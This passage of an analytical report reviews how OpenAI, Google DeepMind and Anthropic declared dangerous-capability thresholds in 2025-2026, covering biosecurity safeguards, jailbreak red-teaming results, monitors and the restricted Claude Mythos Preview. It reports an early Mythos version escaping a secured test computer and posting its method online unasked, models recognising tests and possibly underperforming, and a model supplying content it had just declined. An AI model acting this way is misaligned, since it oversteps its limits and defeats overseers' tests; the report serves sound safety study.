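- It trained the model to refuse all help with weapons and to give only general answers on research that has both peaceful and harmful uses.
- A fast classifier checks all of the agent's traffic for biology. It passes anything relevant to a second AI model, which decides whether the user may see the answer.
- Automated systems and human reviewers look for suspicious accounts. OpenAI can ban the users and, in extreme cases, tell the police.
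- A response team patches jailbreaks, which it finds through social media, a bug bounty and the company's own traffic.
- Access controls, limits on outgoing data and monitoring protect the model's weights.

The company was also building a programme to give vetted institutions, for example in biodefence, a less restricted version.

In June, Heidecke had told Axios that a success rate of 99% would not be enough and that OpenAI needed "near perfection". The published results fell well short of that, although OpenAI deliberately chose hard test cases. The trained model gave a safe response to 88% of the difficult prompts from biologists who were trying to break it. The second-stage monitor caught 84% of the dangerous content in a separate difficult set. If the two layers failed independently, about 2% of such prompts would get past both. The real figure could be higher, since a prompt that gets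 past one layer may well get past the other. OpenAI's argument allows for imperfect filters, because an attacker needs many answers and risks a ban each time, but it fails if someone finds a universal jailbreak and keeps using it without being caught.

Testers did find such jailbreaks before the release. The UK government's AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of the agent. The institute had information that an ordinary attacker would lack, including the monitor's reasoning and OpenAI's policy text. OpenAI reported that it had patched all seven and would give the institute the updated system for further testing. Sixteen testers with relevant PhDs made 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal limits for biological risk. OpenAI fixed each problem or decided on review that the content was allowed. FAR.AI, a research organisation,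 spent 40 hours testing the agent and found three partial weaknesses. It warned that the system relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use, which could become a single point of failure. It still judged the agent harder to jailbreak for biological purposes than comparable models it had tested.

OpenAI also ran an experiment with novices. Contractors with science backgrounds outside biology, and some experienced testers without biosafety training, took two one-hour quizzes on producing the toxin abrin or anthrax. They used search engines for one quiz and had ChatGPT agent for the other. The average abrin score was 44.7% without the agent and 50.5% with it. The average anthrax score was 37.8% without it and 36.9% with it. OpenAI had designed the study to detect a large effect (0.6 standard deviations) and concluded that there wasn't one.

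The participants used a version of the product with safeguards, so the quizzes measured how much help still got through and aren't evidence that the agent itself was harmless. Anthropic's planning trial for Opus 4 had used a model without safeguards, and scores rose from 25% to 63%. The two experiments had different tasks and lengths, so the gap between their results can't be attributed to OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI used its quizzes to argue that users would gain little by collecting harmless-looking pieces of information one at a time. An hour is a short test of that claim, given OpenAI's own view that an attacker would need weeks or months.

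### How others received it

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological security, welcomed the decision. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, Teran praised OpenAI for choosing the High rating without definitive evidence, for its detailed system card and for its use of outside testers. She hoped other developers would copy the approach. She also wrote that the real test would be how the protections performed over the following months, and asked how well they would resist jailbreaks, how OpenAI would vet researchers for special access, and how fast it could detect and stop an attacker. OpenAI's pre-release tests only partly show how well the protections resist jailbreaks, and show almost nothing about the speed of detection and response. To check enforcement, the company sent two days of its testers' traffic through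 the review process, and staff banned every active tester, which shows that the process can work on people who are openly attacking the system.

Press coverage presented the June notice as a warning about future models, as in Nolan (2025), *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk of aiding bioweapons development*. Axios added a "reality check", explaining that OpenAI was worried about novices copying known threats and was not predicting new kinds of weapon. It also noted that Anthropic had taken a similar step the month before. When the agent came out in July, one commentator argued that OpenAI's decision to join Anthropic should be a wake-up call to everyone else. He wrote that sceptics might dismiss Anthropic's declaration as paranoia or salesmanship, but could not plausibly dismiss OpenAI's in the same way.

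The analyst who had found the agent similar to o3 thought OpenAI's safety reporting was about as good as Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's, and better than that of other companies. He noted that OpenAI was for the first time calling a product safe because of its safeguards rather than the model's limited capabilities. He mainly doubted whether the safeguards would stop users from jailbreaking the system repeatedly. He also expected banned users to open other accounts, although OpenAI says it has measures against this. He complained that the system card had only one vague paragraph on security and did not state whether OpenAI met its own High standard. That criticism is fair, because the framework requires High security controls for a High model, and Anthropic had at least described in some detail what it had done to protect its weights.

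### High becomes the default

OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same rating within a month. It repeated the language it had used for the agent, including the admission that it had no definitive evidence. It also introduced a harder test, for which scientists wrote up 52 laboratory procedures they had personally used, with three troubleshooting questions on each. The procedures are not available online, so a model can't look up the answers. OpenAI took the 80th percentile score among 12 experts, 36.4%, as an "indicative threshold", the kind of mark that critics had said was missing. GPT-5 scored one percentage point higher than o3.

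OpenAI continued testing through 2026. In April 2026, SecureBio tested pre-release versions of GPT-5.5. The later version scored 52.0% on the virology questions, higher than any human expert who had taken the test. On all four tests, it scored six to ten percentage points above o3's published results on tests of the same names. The models had therefore improved since 2025, but the rating could not reflect this improvement because High covers everything between the novice threshold and Critical.

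SecureBio's concern had also shifted from novices to experienced users. It thought GPT-5.5 would probably be of limited help to a beginner because it tended to give general direction but withhold practical detail. An experienced person might still benefit from help identifying bottlenecks or choosing design tools. Sometimes the model declined a request, offered a safer alternative, and then supplied much of what the original task required. In one exchange it said it couldn't recommend a tool for a dangerous purpose, but named several correct ones in the next sentence. OpenAI had switched off its separate biology filters for these tests, so ordinary users might not have seen such answers.

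The High rating applied to one product in July 2025, but by mid-2026 it covered models with very different purposes. OpenAI gave the rating to GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a life-sciences model that scored 63.2% on a test built from real laboratory protocols, against 55.8% for GPT-5.5. It then gave the same rating to all three GPT-5.6 models (Sol, Terra and Luna). In August 2026 OpenAI gave users of ChatGPT's free tier a new default model for everyday conversation, and rated the models in that release High as well.

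OpenAI still published biology results with these releases. The system card for GPT-5.5 Instant, a model for quick everyday answers, covers at least four biology tests, including the virology, protocol and tacit knowledge tests that OpenAI had given o3. But it is hard to see how any result could have changed the rating. Models that had started close to the High threshold kept improving, and the safeguards were already in place, so OpenAI had little to gain from arguing that a new model was below High.

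By November 2026, OpenAI's wording was firmer. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026), an independent writer on AI, quotes the company's statement that it had "determined" that both GPT-6.2 models "meet" the High threshold in biology and chemistry. In August it had still been "treating" its models as High, and it had made no such determination when it rated ChatGPT agent. Mowshowitz reports that the new models did slightly worse than their predecessor on the tests for High, so the firmer wording doesn't reflect a rise in scores from the previous model. It may reflect the gains since 2025, or that nobody at OpenAI still expected to reverse the rating.

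It is unclear whether new models have reached Critical, the higher threshold, which covers helping experts create new biological agents. In 2025 experts from the security firm Signature Science tested whether ChatGPT agent could help design new threats. They rated none of its answers Critical and found that it summarised published work well but added little beyond existing resources. In November 2026 OpenAI again rated its models High, not Critical, in biology, although by then it had rated them Critical in cybersecurity. Mowshowitz saw a small net gain on the Critical-level tests. He doubted that the models deserved the Critical rating but was "not so confident that they don't". He also worried that a model might recognise a test and deliberately do badly on it, which would make a low score less reassuring.

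### Novices in a laboratory

All of these ratings rely on written or computer-based tests, interviews and expert opinion, but the threshold is about what a novice could actually make. In February 2026 Hong and colleagues published a randomized trial that came closer to measuring this. They gave 153 novices a series of biology tasks in a real laboratory. Some of the novices had help from mid-2025 AI models, and the others had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group.

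If the groups were about equal in size, those percentages amount to four people and five people. With so few successes, the trial could not measure the effect on completion precisely. A rough 95% interval puts the chance of finishing with AI help anywhere from about a fifth to nearly three times the chance without it. The researchers also combined the results of the separate tasks and estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. That estimate is also uncertain enough that AI help could plausibly have had no effect.

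The two results can both be right. Suppose a project has three independent steps and AI makes success at each one 1.4 times as likely. The chance of completing all three then rises by a factor of about 2.7, which is just inside the range consistent with the completion figures. A modest benefit per task could matter over a long project, and a trial with nine successful participants could easily fail to detect that benefit.

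The trial supports the cautious wording in the 2025 declarations over the confident wording. OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence of meaningful help to novices, and the best laboratory evidence on models of that period did not provide any. Barak's argument that models now offered more than a search engine looks weaker, at least for practical work, since people with only the internet finished about as often as those with a model. Anthropic's planning trial had found an uplift of 2.53 for Opus 4, and the laboratory estimate of 1.4 suggests that much of the benefit in planning may disappear in laboratory work. The comparison is loose because the tasks and measures were different.

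The trial doesn't show that either company was wrong to add safeguards. Both had said only that they could not rule out the danger, and the trial's results are too uncertain to rule it out. The trial measured the average effect on volunteers, whereas OpenAI's experts were worried about the rare novice who persists for months. Most participants failed with or without AI, which is reassuring about beginners in general but is weak evidence about someone with more time and a strong motive.

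The trial is even weaker evidence about the models of 2026. GPT-5.5 scored about ten points higher than o3 on SecureBio's virology test, but o3 had already scored nearly twice as high as the human experts, and novices using models of that generation still rarely finished the laboratory work. We therefore can't infer from written scores how much better a novice would do in a laboratory with a newer model. OpenAI wrote in June 2025 that it was investing in laboratory studies of novices doing harmless stand-in tasks. It has since determined that GPT-6.2 meets the High threshold, but no comparable randomized trial with 2026 models appears to have been published, so there has not yet been a public test of whether the model has the ability that threshold describes.

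## Google DeepMind reports alert thresholds in its model cards, 2025 to 2026

On 1 August 2025, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. The company could not say whether the model had reached its own threshold for CBRN weapons. Anthropic and OpenAI had publicised similar findings when they launched their models, but Google reported its finding on page 8 of a 20-page model card, the document in which it describes a model's tests and safeguards.

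Google had already reported a warning about Gemini 2.5 Pro's hacking abilities, and more warnings followed. Most concern an alert threshold, which Google sets below the matching Critical Capability Level.

### What an alert means and requires

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) calls the gap between the alert threshold and the Critical Capability Level a "safety buffer". If a model stays below the alert threshold, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next round of tests will reach the critical level.

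Suppose the Critical Capability Level corresponds to 80 points on some test and models gain at most 15 points between rounds of testing. Google would then set the alert threshold at 65. A model that scores 60 raises no concern before the next round, but the successor to a model that scores 68 might exceed 80 before anyone tests again. Real alert thresholds can also draw on expert opinion, so outsiders don't always have a score to compare.

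Under version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google must write a response plan after an alert, and most plans will add safeguards. If Google judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the capability level, the plan may include moving the alert threshold. Google needs this option in case it has set the threshold too low, but it also lets the company end an alert without changing the model.

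The framework requires a safety case only once a model has reached the Critical Capability Level. Even then, Google may take into account that a competitor's public model has the same ability and weaker safeguards, because Google's release would then add little risk. This reasoning is reasonable for a single release, but if every developer applied it, safeguards across the industry would fall to the level of the least careful company.

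In the framework, Google says it "aims" to inform governments if a model has reached a Critical Capability Level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. It does not promise to announce alerts to the public.

The table shows what Google has reported about cybersecurity and CBRN weapons for five models.

| Model | Cybersecurity | CBRN weapons | Google's response |
|---|---|---|---|
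| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Alert reached, critical level not reached | No alert | Safeguards and more frequent testing |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | Alert reached, with 4 of 12 hard challenges solved; critical level not reached | Alert reached; more evaluation needed on the critical level | Extra CBRN safeguards, backed by a safety case |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Alert reached, with 11 of 12 hard challenges and 0 of 13 newer ones solved; critical level not reached | No alert | Kept the safeguards |
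| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | Alert reached, with stronger results than Gemini 3 Pro; critical level not reached | No alert | Kept the safeguards |
| Gemini 4 Argon, October 2026 | Cannot rule out that the model is approaching the critical level | The same, for biological weapons | New safeguards and a limited first release |

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and its late model card

The cybersecurity alert concerned Cyber Uplift 1, which Google defined at the time as the ability to help significantly with high-impact attacks, cutting the attacker's costs to a tenth or less. The main test was a set of 48 hacking challenges in which the model had to break into a simulated system and retrieve hidden information. The challenges covered four skills: researching the target, building tools, using existing tools and avoiding detection.

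Google counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once, and it allowed the Gemini 2.5 models 50 attempts at each hard challenge. A model with a 1.4% chance of success per attempt would therefore have an even chance of getting credit. This lenient rule suits an early warning because a determined attacker can also try many times.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, though it promoted the model as its most capable. On 9 April, Fortune (2025) reported that critics said the omission broke promises Google had made at a White House meeting in July 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. Google said in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) that it publishes a detailed technical report once per model family, after the models become generally available.

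That explains why the full report came late, but it doesn't answer the main complaint, which was that people were already using the model before Google had published any safety results for it. The delay mattered more because this was the first Gemini model to reach an alert threshold.

When Google did publish a card, an AI governance expert called it "meager" and "worrisome", according to Fortune. The magazine noted that Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as short and had drawn similar criticism. OpenAI had declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model".

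### Deep Think and the CBRN threshold

Deep Think is a version of Gemini 2.5 that pursues several lines of reasoning in parallel before it answers. Google ran its full set of dangerous-capability tests because the model differed so much from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind concluded in its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) that the model had "enough technical knowledge in certain CBRN scenarios and stages" to reach the alert threshold.

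Google used four kinds of evidence:

- On three sets of multiple-choice questions from outside groups, Deep Think scored higher than any earlier Gemini model. Google regards this knowledge as necessary for causing severe harm but not sufficient.
- Specialists graded its written answers on biological, radiological and nuclear topics. The answers were often more detailed than those of earlier models and sometimes more accurate, but they did not help consistently at every crucial step.
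- Eight internal and seven external experts worked through attack scenarios with the model. They then estimated how much it would improve an attacker's chances and how much time it would save.
- Independent testers reported interim results. The model planned better than before and sometimes gave usable technical help, but it also made errors that only an expert would notice.

Google concluded that the model had reached the alert threshold mainly because of the experts' estimates and the model's general abilities. The experts disagreed about how likely an attack would be to succeed without AI, but they thought the model helped substantially more than web searches in some parts of the process. Google did not publish their estimates, and it withheld the scenarios to prevent misuse.

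To reach the Critical Capability Level, a model had to make an attacker substantially more able to cause mass casualties. Helping with some parts of an attack was not enough by itself, because an attack can fail at any of several steps, and help with a few of them may matter a great deal or not at all.

In an invented example, an attack has five independent steps and a novice has a 30% chance of completing each, so the chance of completing all five is about 0.2%. If a model doubles the novice's chances at three steps, the overall chance rises eightfold, to about 1.9%. But if one of the other two steps is practically impossible for a novice, the overall chance stays near zero. To decide whether Deep Think had reached the level, Google therefore had to know how the model affected the hardest steps.

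Google wrote that it needed "more detailed study" before making a final assessment, and that outside testing would continue. It did not name any tests or give a date for the results.

It also described its finding in two ways. In the results table, it wrote that it needed more evaluation to determine whether the model had reached the level. Eleven pages later, in the part on safeguards, it wrote that "we cannot rule out" that the model had reached it. The second wording is a precautionary declaration like those for Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent, but a reader who stopped at the table could mistake the finding for a routine request for more tests.

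In response, Google added protections to stop the model from giving dangerous answers and limited how often people could use it. Automated systems review usage afterwards and pass suspicious cases to human reviewers, including CBRN specialists. Google can also disable abusive accounts. Its internal Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed a safety case before the launch. Google said its protection of the model's weights already met the standard it recommended for the Critical Capability Level.

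These steps go beyond what an alert alone requires. But Google published no figures on how well the new safeguards worked, so outsiders had to trust the company that they were enough. OpenAI, by contrast, had reported two weeks earlier how often its own filters missed dangerous content.

### How Google settled the question

In November 2025, Google wrote in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) that it had initially been unable to rule out that Deep Think had reached the Critical Capability Level (CCL), but that "our subsequent analysis confirmed that the CCL was not met". Google answered its open question within about four months, whereas Anthropic does not appear to have published a finding on Claude Opus 4. But Google gave its answer in one sentence, without presenting test results or explaining what the analysis had involved.

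Google DeepMind (2025) had also changed the threshold in the third version of its framework, published on 22 September. Under the new wording, a model reaches CBRN Uplift 1 if it helps attackers with low to medium resources in ways that create "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm depends on how likely an attack is and how bad it would be, so a model could make one person much more capable and still add little expected harm if almost nobody would attempt an attack.

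Google did not say which wording it had used for its final verdict on Deep Think. It applied the new wording to Gemini 3 Pro and found that the model had not reached even the alert threshold. Gemini 3 Pro received a milder rating than Deep Think, even though it did better on a set of laboratory biology questions and showed no significant change on a virology test.

Google DeepMind attributed this partly to the new framework, which it considers better calibrated to real-world harm. It also had new evidence. Expert attackers found that Gemini 3 Pro mostly saved time by summarising public information and offered little new. Outside testers thought the model might save trained users time but gave untrained users minimal help and sometimes made them do worse. Google also looked at early results from a laboratory trial of novices by Panoplia Laboratories, probably the one Hong and colleagues published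 in February 2026. That trial included Gemini 2.5 Pro but not Gemini 3 Pro.

The evidence gives good reason to doubt that Gemini 3 Pro had reached the Critical Capability Level. The reason the alert ended is less clear, because Google changed the alert threshold and improved its tests at the same time. Google could have clarified this by reporting whether Gemini 3 Pro would have reached the old threshold. It kept its CBRN safeguards in place, so the change had no obvious effect on users.

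### A harder test for cyberattacks

Hacking scores, by contrast, rose, with Gemini 3 Pro solving 11 of the 12 hard challenges, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. It solved two of the 11 through unintended shortcuts, but Google's specialists thought it could probably have solved them properly and counted both. In August, Google had reported only four for Deep Think, so the older models' scores evidently depended on how the company ran the test.

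By then, Google had prepared 13 harder challenges. Each one simulates a complete attack, in which the model has to find a weakness, exploit it, explore the network and break in again. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them. Google concluded that the model had reached the alert threshold but not the Critical Capability Level.

The harder set is a better match for a threshold that concerns real attacks. The zero is more reassuring if the model made many attempts, but Google says only that it made between 10 and 200 per challenge across its hacking tests. If a model fails a challenge 200 times, its true success rate is very probably below about 1.5%, but after 10 failures the rate could still be as high as 26%. Google called these results preliminary and hoped to report more details later.

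Google DeepMind's next report, in February 2026, contained fewer details. It covered Gemini 3.1 Pro in a few paragraphs and a short table at the end of a nine-page card. The company wrote that the model's hacking abilities had increased but remained below the critical level, and gave no scores for either set of challenges. It also tested the model in Deep Think mode, which did considerably worse once the company accounted for the extra computing it used.

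On CBRN weapons, Google described the information Gemini 3 Pro gave as accurate and "occasionally actionable". It described Gemini 3.1 Pro's as "highly accurate and actionable", but still too incomplete at critical stages to give attackers the help the threshold describes. Gemini 3.1 Pro remained below the alert threshold, even in Deep Think mode. The descriptions show improvement from one model to the next, but without scores, nobody outside Google could tell how much of the safety buffer was left.

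Google said in its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) that the card included more essential information than earlier ones. Google DeepMind says on its website that its safety reports contain the full results and its model cards summarise them. This works when a new model has its own safety report, but for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google referred readers to the report on Gemini 3 Pro, a weaker model.

### Tracked Capability Levels

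In April 2026, Google DeepMind added a second kind of threshold, the Tracked Capability Level, for harm that is "significant" but not "severe". An alert indicates that a model may soon reach a Critical Capability Level, whereas a Tracked Capability Level describes an ability that is already dangerous. When a model reaches a Tracked Capability Level for misuse, Google must add safeguards and assess the remaining risk, and an internal body must accept that risk before a general release. Google does not need a full safety case.

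There are two of these levels. The one for CBRN weapons covers help to the same kinds of attackers as the Critical Capability Level, but for less damaging attacks. A model will probably reach it before the Critical Capability Level, since smaller attacks are generally easier to carry out. Google would then have to address the danger itself, whereas an alert may lead only to further analysis.

On the frontierrisk blog, a member of the Centre for the Governance of AI welcomed the new levels in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* but pointed out that Google does not explain how significant harm differs from severe harm. Google can therefore decide case by case whether a finding belongs to the lower or higher level. The reviewer also criticised the framework for leaving unclear when outside experts would take part and who inside the company could block a release. Version 3.1 was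 the first that Google published without a press release.

The other new level concerns stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to get around oversight and to understand its own circumstances. A model reaches it if Google cannot rule out that, without extra safeguards, the model could significantly undermine human control. In 2025, Google used an almost identical definition for a Critical Capability Level called Instrumental Reasoning Level 1, so it has moved this ability to a lower category. Google also no longer lists the second instrumental reasoning level, which covered models that could undermine control even while someone monitored their reasoning.

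The move made Google's duties firmer, even though the new label is weaker. The old level, which Google had called exploratory, placed few obligations on the company and had no explicit rules for what risk it would accept. Under the new framework, once a model reaches the level, Google must carry out periodic risk assessments, including of high-risk uses inside the company, and add safeguards if it finds the risk unacceptable. However, the level no longer has an early warning, because the new framework defines alert thresholds only for Critical Capability Levels.

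Google's models were improving at situational awareness. In February, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded almost every time on three situational awareness challenges that no earlier model could solve consistently. Google judged it to be below the alert threshold because it did not perform consistently on the other challenges.

### Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google’s new AI model*, Google first gave the model to trusted cybersecurity specialists and took part in the US government's voluntary pre-release access process. The specialists received a version without restrictions on hacking so that they could find and fix software weaknesses. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* reports that Google wanted stronger safeguards in four areas before a wider release, including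 protection against misuse and monitoring for misaligned behaviour.

In October 2026, Google published its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* to accompany the model card. Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes the report's main finding. Google saw "a significant step up in capability" and could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, was "approaching" three thresholds: the Critical Capability Levels for cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the Tracked Capability Level for stealth and situational awareness.

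Read literally, this is a weaker statement than the one Google made about Deep Think. In 2025 Google could not rule out that Deep Think had reached the level, whereas in 2026 it could not rule out that this model was getting close, which is roughly what an alert means. But Google also wrote that the cybersecurity finding indicated "a potential for significant uplift of threat actors", which sounds like a description of the level itself. Mowshowitz took the finding to mean that the model had potentially crossed key thresholds, and he called Google's table of thresholds "very sloppy and confusing". The wording has failed as a warning if a specialist who reads these reports closely cannot be sure what a developer has declared.

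The report is far more detailed than the earlier model cards. Google DeepMind includes sections on how well its safeguards resist jailbreaks, which it had not quantified for Deep Think, and on whether the model recognises tests and deliberately underperforms. Mowshowitz welcomed the length but complained that he often could not tell what a score meant. He also thought that Google had switched between two older models in its comparisons so that Argon always came out ahead. He reported that Argon recognised tests much more often than earlier models did, and that the evidence on how much this affected the results was mixed.

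Google publicised these findings more than those on Deep Think, with a separate post on its main blog on 13 October, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* by Dragan and Popa (2026). Gemini 2.5 Pro, the first model to reach the cybersecurity alert, had been released about a year and a half earlier. Google designed the alert as an early warning, but had reported it for model after model. Either the first alert came very early, or Google's harder tests and reworded threshold moved the critical level further away, and the published results do not show which.

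## Anthropic restricts the release of Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available, largely because of its hacking abilities. The company's safety framework did not require this restriction. In the 2025 cases, the developers had released their models with extra protections. This time the warning cost Anthropic most of the sales it could have made from its best model, at least for a while.

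### What Anthropic said the model could do

A hacker usually has to find a vulnerability (a flaw in a piece of software) and then develop an exploit (a way of using that flaw to crash the software or take control of it). Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claimed that AI models could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at both. It said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of vulnerabilities unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and had found nearly all of them without human guidance.

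Anthropic described three examples, which the software's developers had already fixed. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another had gone undetected for 16 years in FFmpeg, a widely used video tool, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times. In the third, the model combined several flaws in Linux to go from an ordinary user's access to full control of the machine.

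Anthropic published cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from the hidden details, for many of the flaws that software developers had not yet fixed. Once Anthropic releases the details, anyone can recompute the hashes and confirm that the company had those details in April. Outsiders have no similar way to check the biology results that AI developers withhold.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) also reports controlled tests. Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges in one set of hacking puzzles on every attempt, so the set could no longer measure progress. In a more informative test, Anthropic gave the model 50 groups of crashes that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found in an old version of the Firefox browser, and asked it to turn them into working exploits. Opus 4.6 had originally managed this only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did it reliably and could exploit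 four different flaws, whereas Opus 4.6 could exploit only one. The test left out the browser's sandbox, which normally contains such attacks, so success did not amount to taking over a user's computer.

Outside testers also found limits in Mythos Preview, which failed to discover any new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. An earlier version did break out of a secured test computer when a simulated user told it to try. It then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked.

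### Who received the model

Anthropic gave eleven launch partners access to Claude Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing. The partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. All of them could use the model only for cybersecurity.

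Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in free usage. After that, they would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security groups and promised to report its findings publicly within 90 days.

Anthropic did not block the partners' hacking requests, because a defender often has to write an exploit to prove that a flaw is real, and a filter can't easily distinguish that from an attack. Anthropic instead relied on choosing trustworthy partners and using automated monitors to look for signs of misuse.

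The restriction did not apply to Anthropic's own staff, who had been using an early version widely since 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. The company was worried enough about this internal use to hold a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour before allowing it, which it had never done before.

### A warning outside the framework

In a footnote to the system card, Anthropic wrote that its decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Under that policy, it had assessed the model for four risks: known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned behaviour by the model, and the automation of research. None of these covers hacking by a human attacker. Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks remained low, and thought the risk from novel weapons would be low even if it released the model to everyone.

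Unlike OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Anthropic had no cybersecurity threshold, so the announcement was not, strictly speaking, a declaration about a capability threshold.

Anthropic deserves some credit for doing more than its own rules required. The episode also shows a weakness in the framework, because Anthropic had to improvise when it found an ability it considered too dangerous to sell. It said it would need safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs before it released similar models widely. But it set no test for those safeguards, so it could end the restriction whenever it judged them good enough.

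In *Claude Mythos*, on his blog thezvi, Mowshowitz compared the decision with a well-known precedent, OpenAI's initial refusal to release GPT-2, an early language model that turned out to be harmless. He thought the concern about GPT-2 had been reasonable but vague, whereas Mythos Preview would give attackers specific ways into almost all the world's software. Someone who remembers GPT-2 might still ask for evidence from outside Anthropic.

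### The UK institute's network tests

The best evidence of that kind comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The institute had built a simulated corporate network where a model must complete a 32-step attack, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. It estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. This kind of test, called a cyber range, is harder than a set of separate puzzles because the model has to sustain a long plan.

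Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. It did not finish a second range, which simulates an industrial control system. It got stuck in that range's ordinary computer network, so the result provides little evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

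The second report, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, came out in May and covered a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the corporate attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10. The rise from three corporate completions to six could easily be luck, since a gap at least that large would occur about 37% of the time if both versions had the same chance of success. The first completions of the industrial attack are better evidence of improvement.

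These networks were much easier targets than a well-run company's. The institute gave the model network access at the start, so it did not have to break in from outside. Nobody was defending the networks, they lacked common security tools, and the tests did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself. It could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

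Even modest defences could make a large difference to an attack with so many steps. Suppose, for illustration, that defenders had a 5% chance of noticing and stopping the attacker at each of the 32 steps. A model that finishes 60% of its attempts on an undefended network would then finish only about 12%. However, an attacker can run a model many times against many targets, and the institute found that Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the testers' computing limit.

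### How large the advance was

Some sceptics argued that Anthropic had exaggerated. They pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several hacking tests and had been released without disaster. The UK results gave them some support, because GPT-5.5 finished the corporate attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the first version of Mythos Preview that the institute tested.

The research group Epoch AI reviewed the dispute in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found that people had been comparing different versions of the model. An early version was close to GPT-5.5, but the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. Many of the tests were also too easy to separate Mythos from GPT-5.5, since both scored near the maximum.

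Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit development, into a single index. On that index, the April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. The UK institute had earlier estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete doubled every 4.7 months. It found that both models substantially exceeded that estimate, but could not tell whether they reflected a faster trend or a one-time jump.

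The evidence on finding vulnerabilities is less clear. Together, 21 notable organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. But Anthropic was paying for a lot of searching at the time, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked piece of software that its maintainers had already examined with other AI tools. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found problems better than the earlier tools had.

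Other experts read the evidence differently. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the think tank IAPS, describes the discovery of unknown flaws as the model's most significant advance. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, judged the model to be as capable as elite security researchers. Epoch AI's explanation is consistent with much of this. It thinks Mythos Preview may be only somewhat better at finding flaws, but saves security staff a lot of time because it is better at judging which flaws matter and raises fewer false alarms, partly because it can write an exploit to check that a flaw is real.

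A company that calls its product too dangerous to sell is also advertising the product's power. Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to impress people, since it filed confidentially to go public less than two months later. The UK tests are strong evidence that it didn't invent the danger, because a government institute designed them and saw the model carry out complete attacks. The tests don't establish the company's motives, and an accurate warning can still be good publicity. They also don't settle the broadest claim, about flaws in every major operating system and browser. Settling that depends on the details Anthropic releases as developers fix the flaws.

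### Governments respond

JPMorganChase was the only bank among the launch partners. In its April report, the UK institute advised organisations to install security updates, control access and keep thorough logs. By May, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had published advice on using AI models to find vulnerabilities.

On 2 June, a US executive order on advanced AI and security set up a clearing house through which government agencies coordinate on software vulnerabilities. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it worked closely with the government, including the Treasury and the Office of the National Cyber Director, for ten weeks as officials developed their approach. Those ten weeks began about two weeks after the Mythos announcement. The timing suggests that the model influenced the order, but Anthropic does not claim that the model prompted it, and the company had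 been discussing the model with officials before the announcement.

### Fable 5 and the export controls

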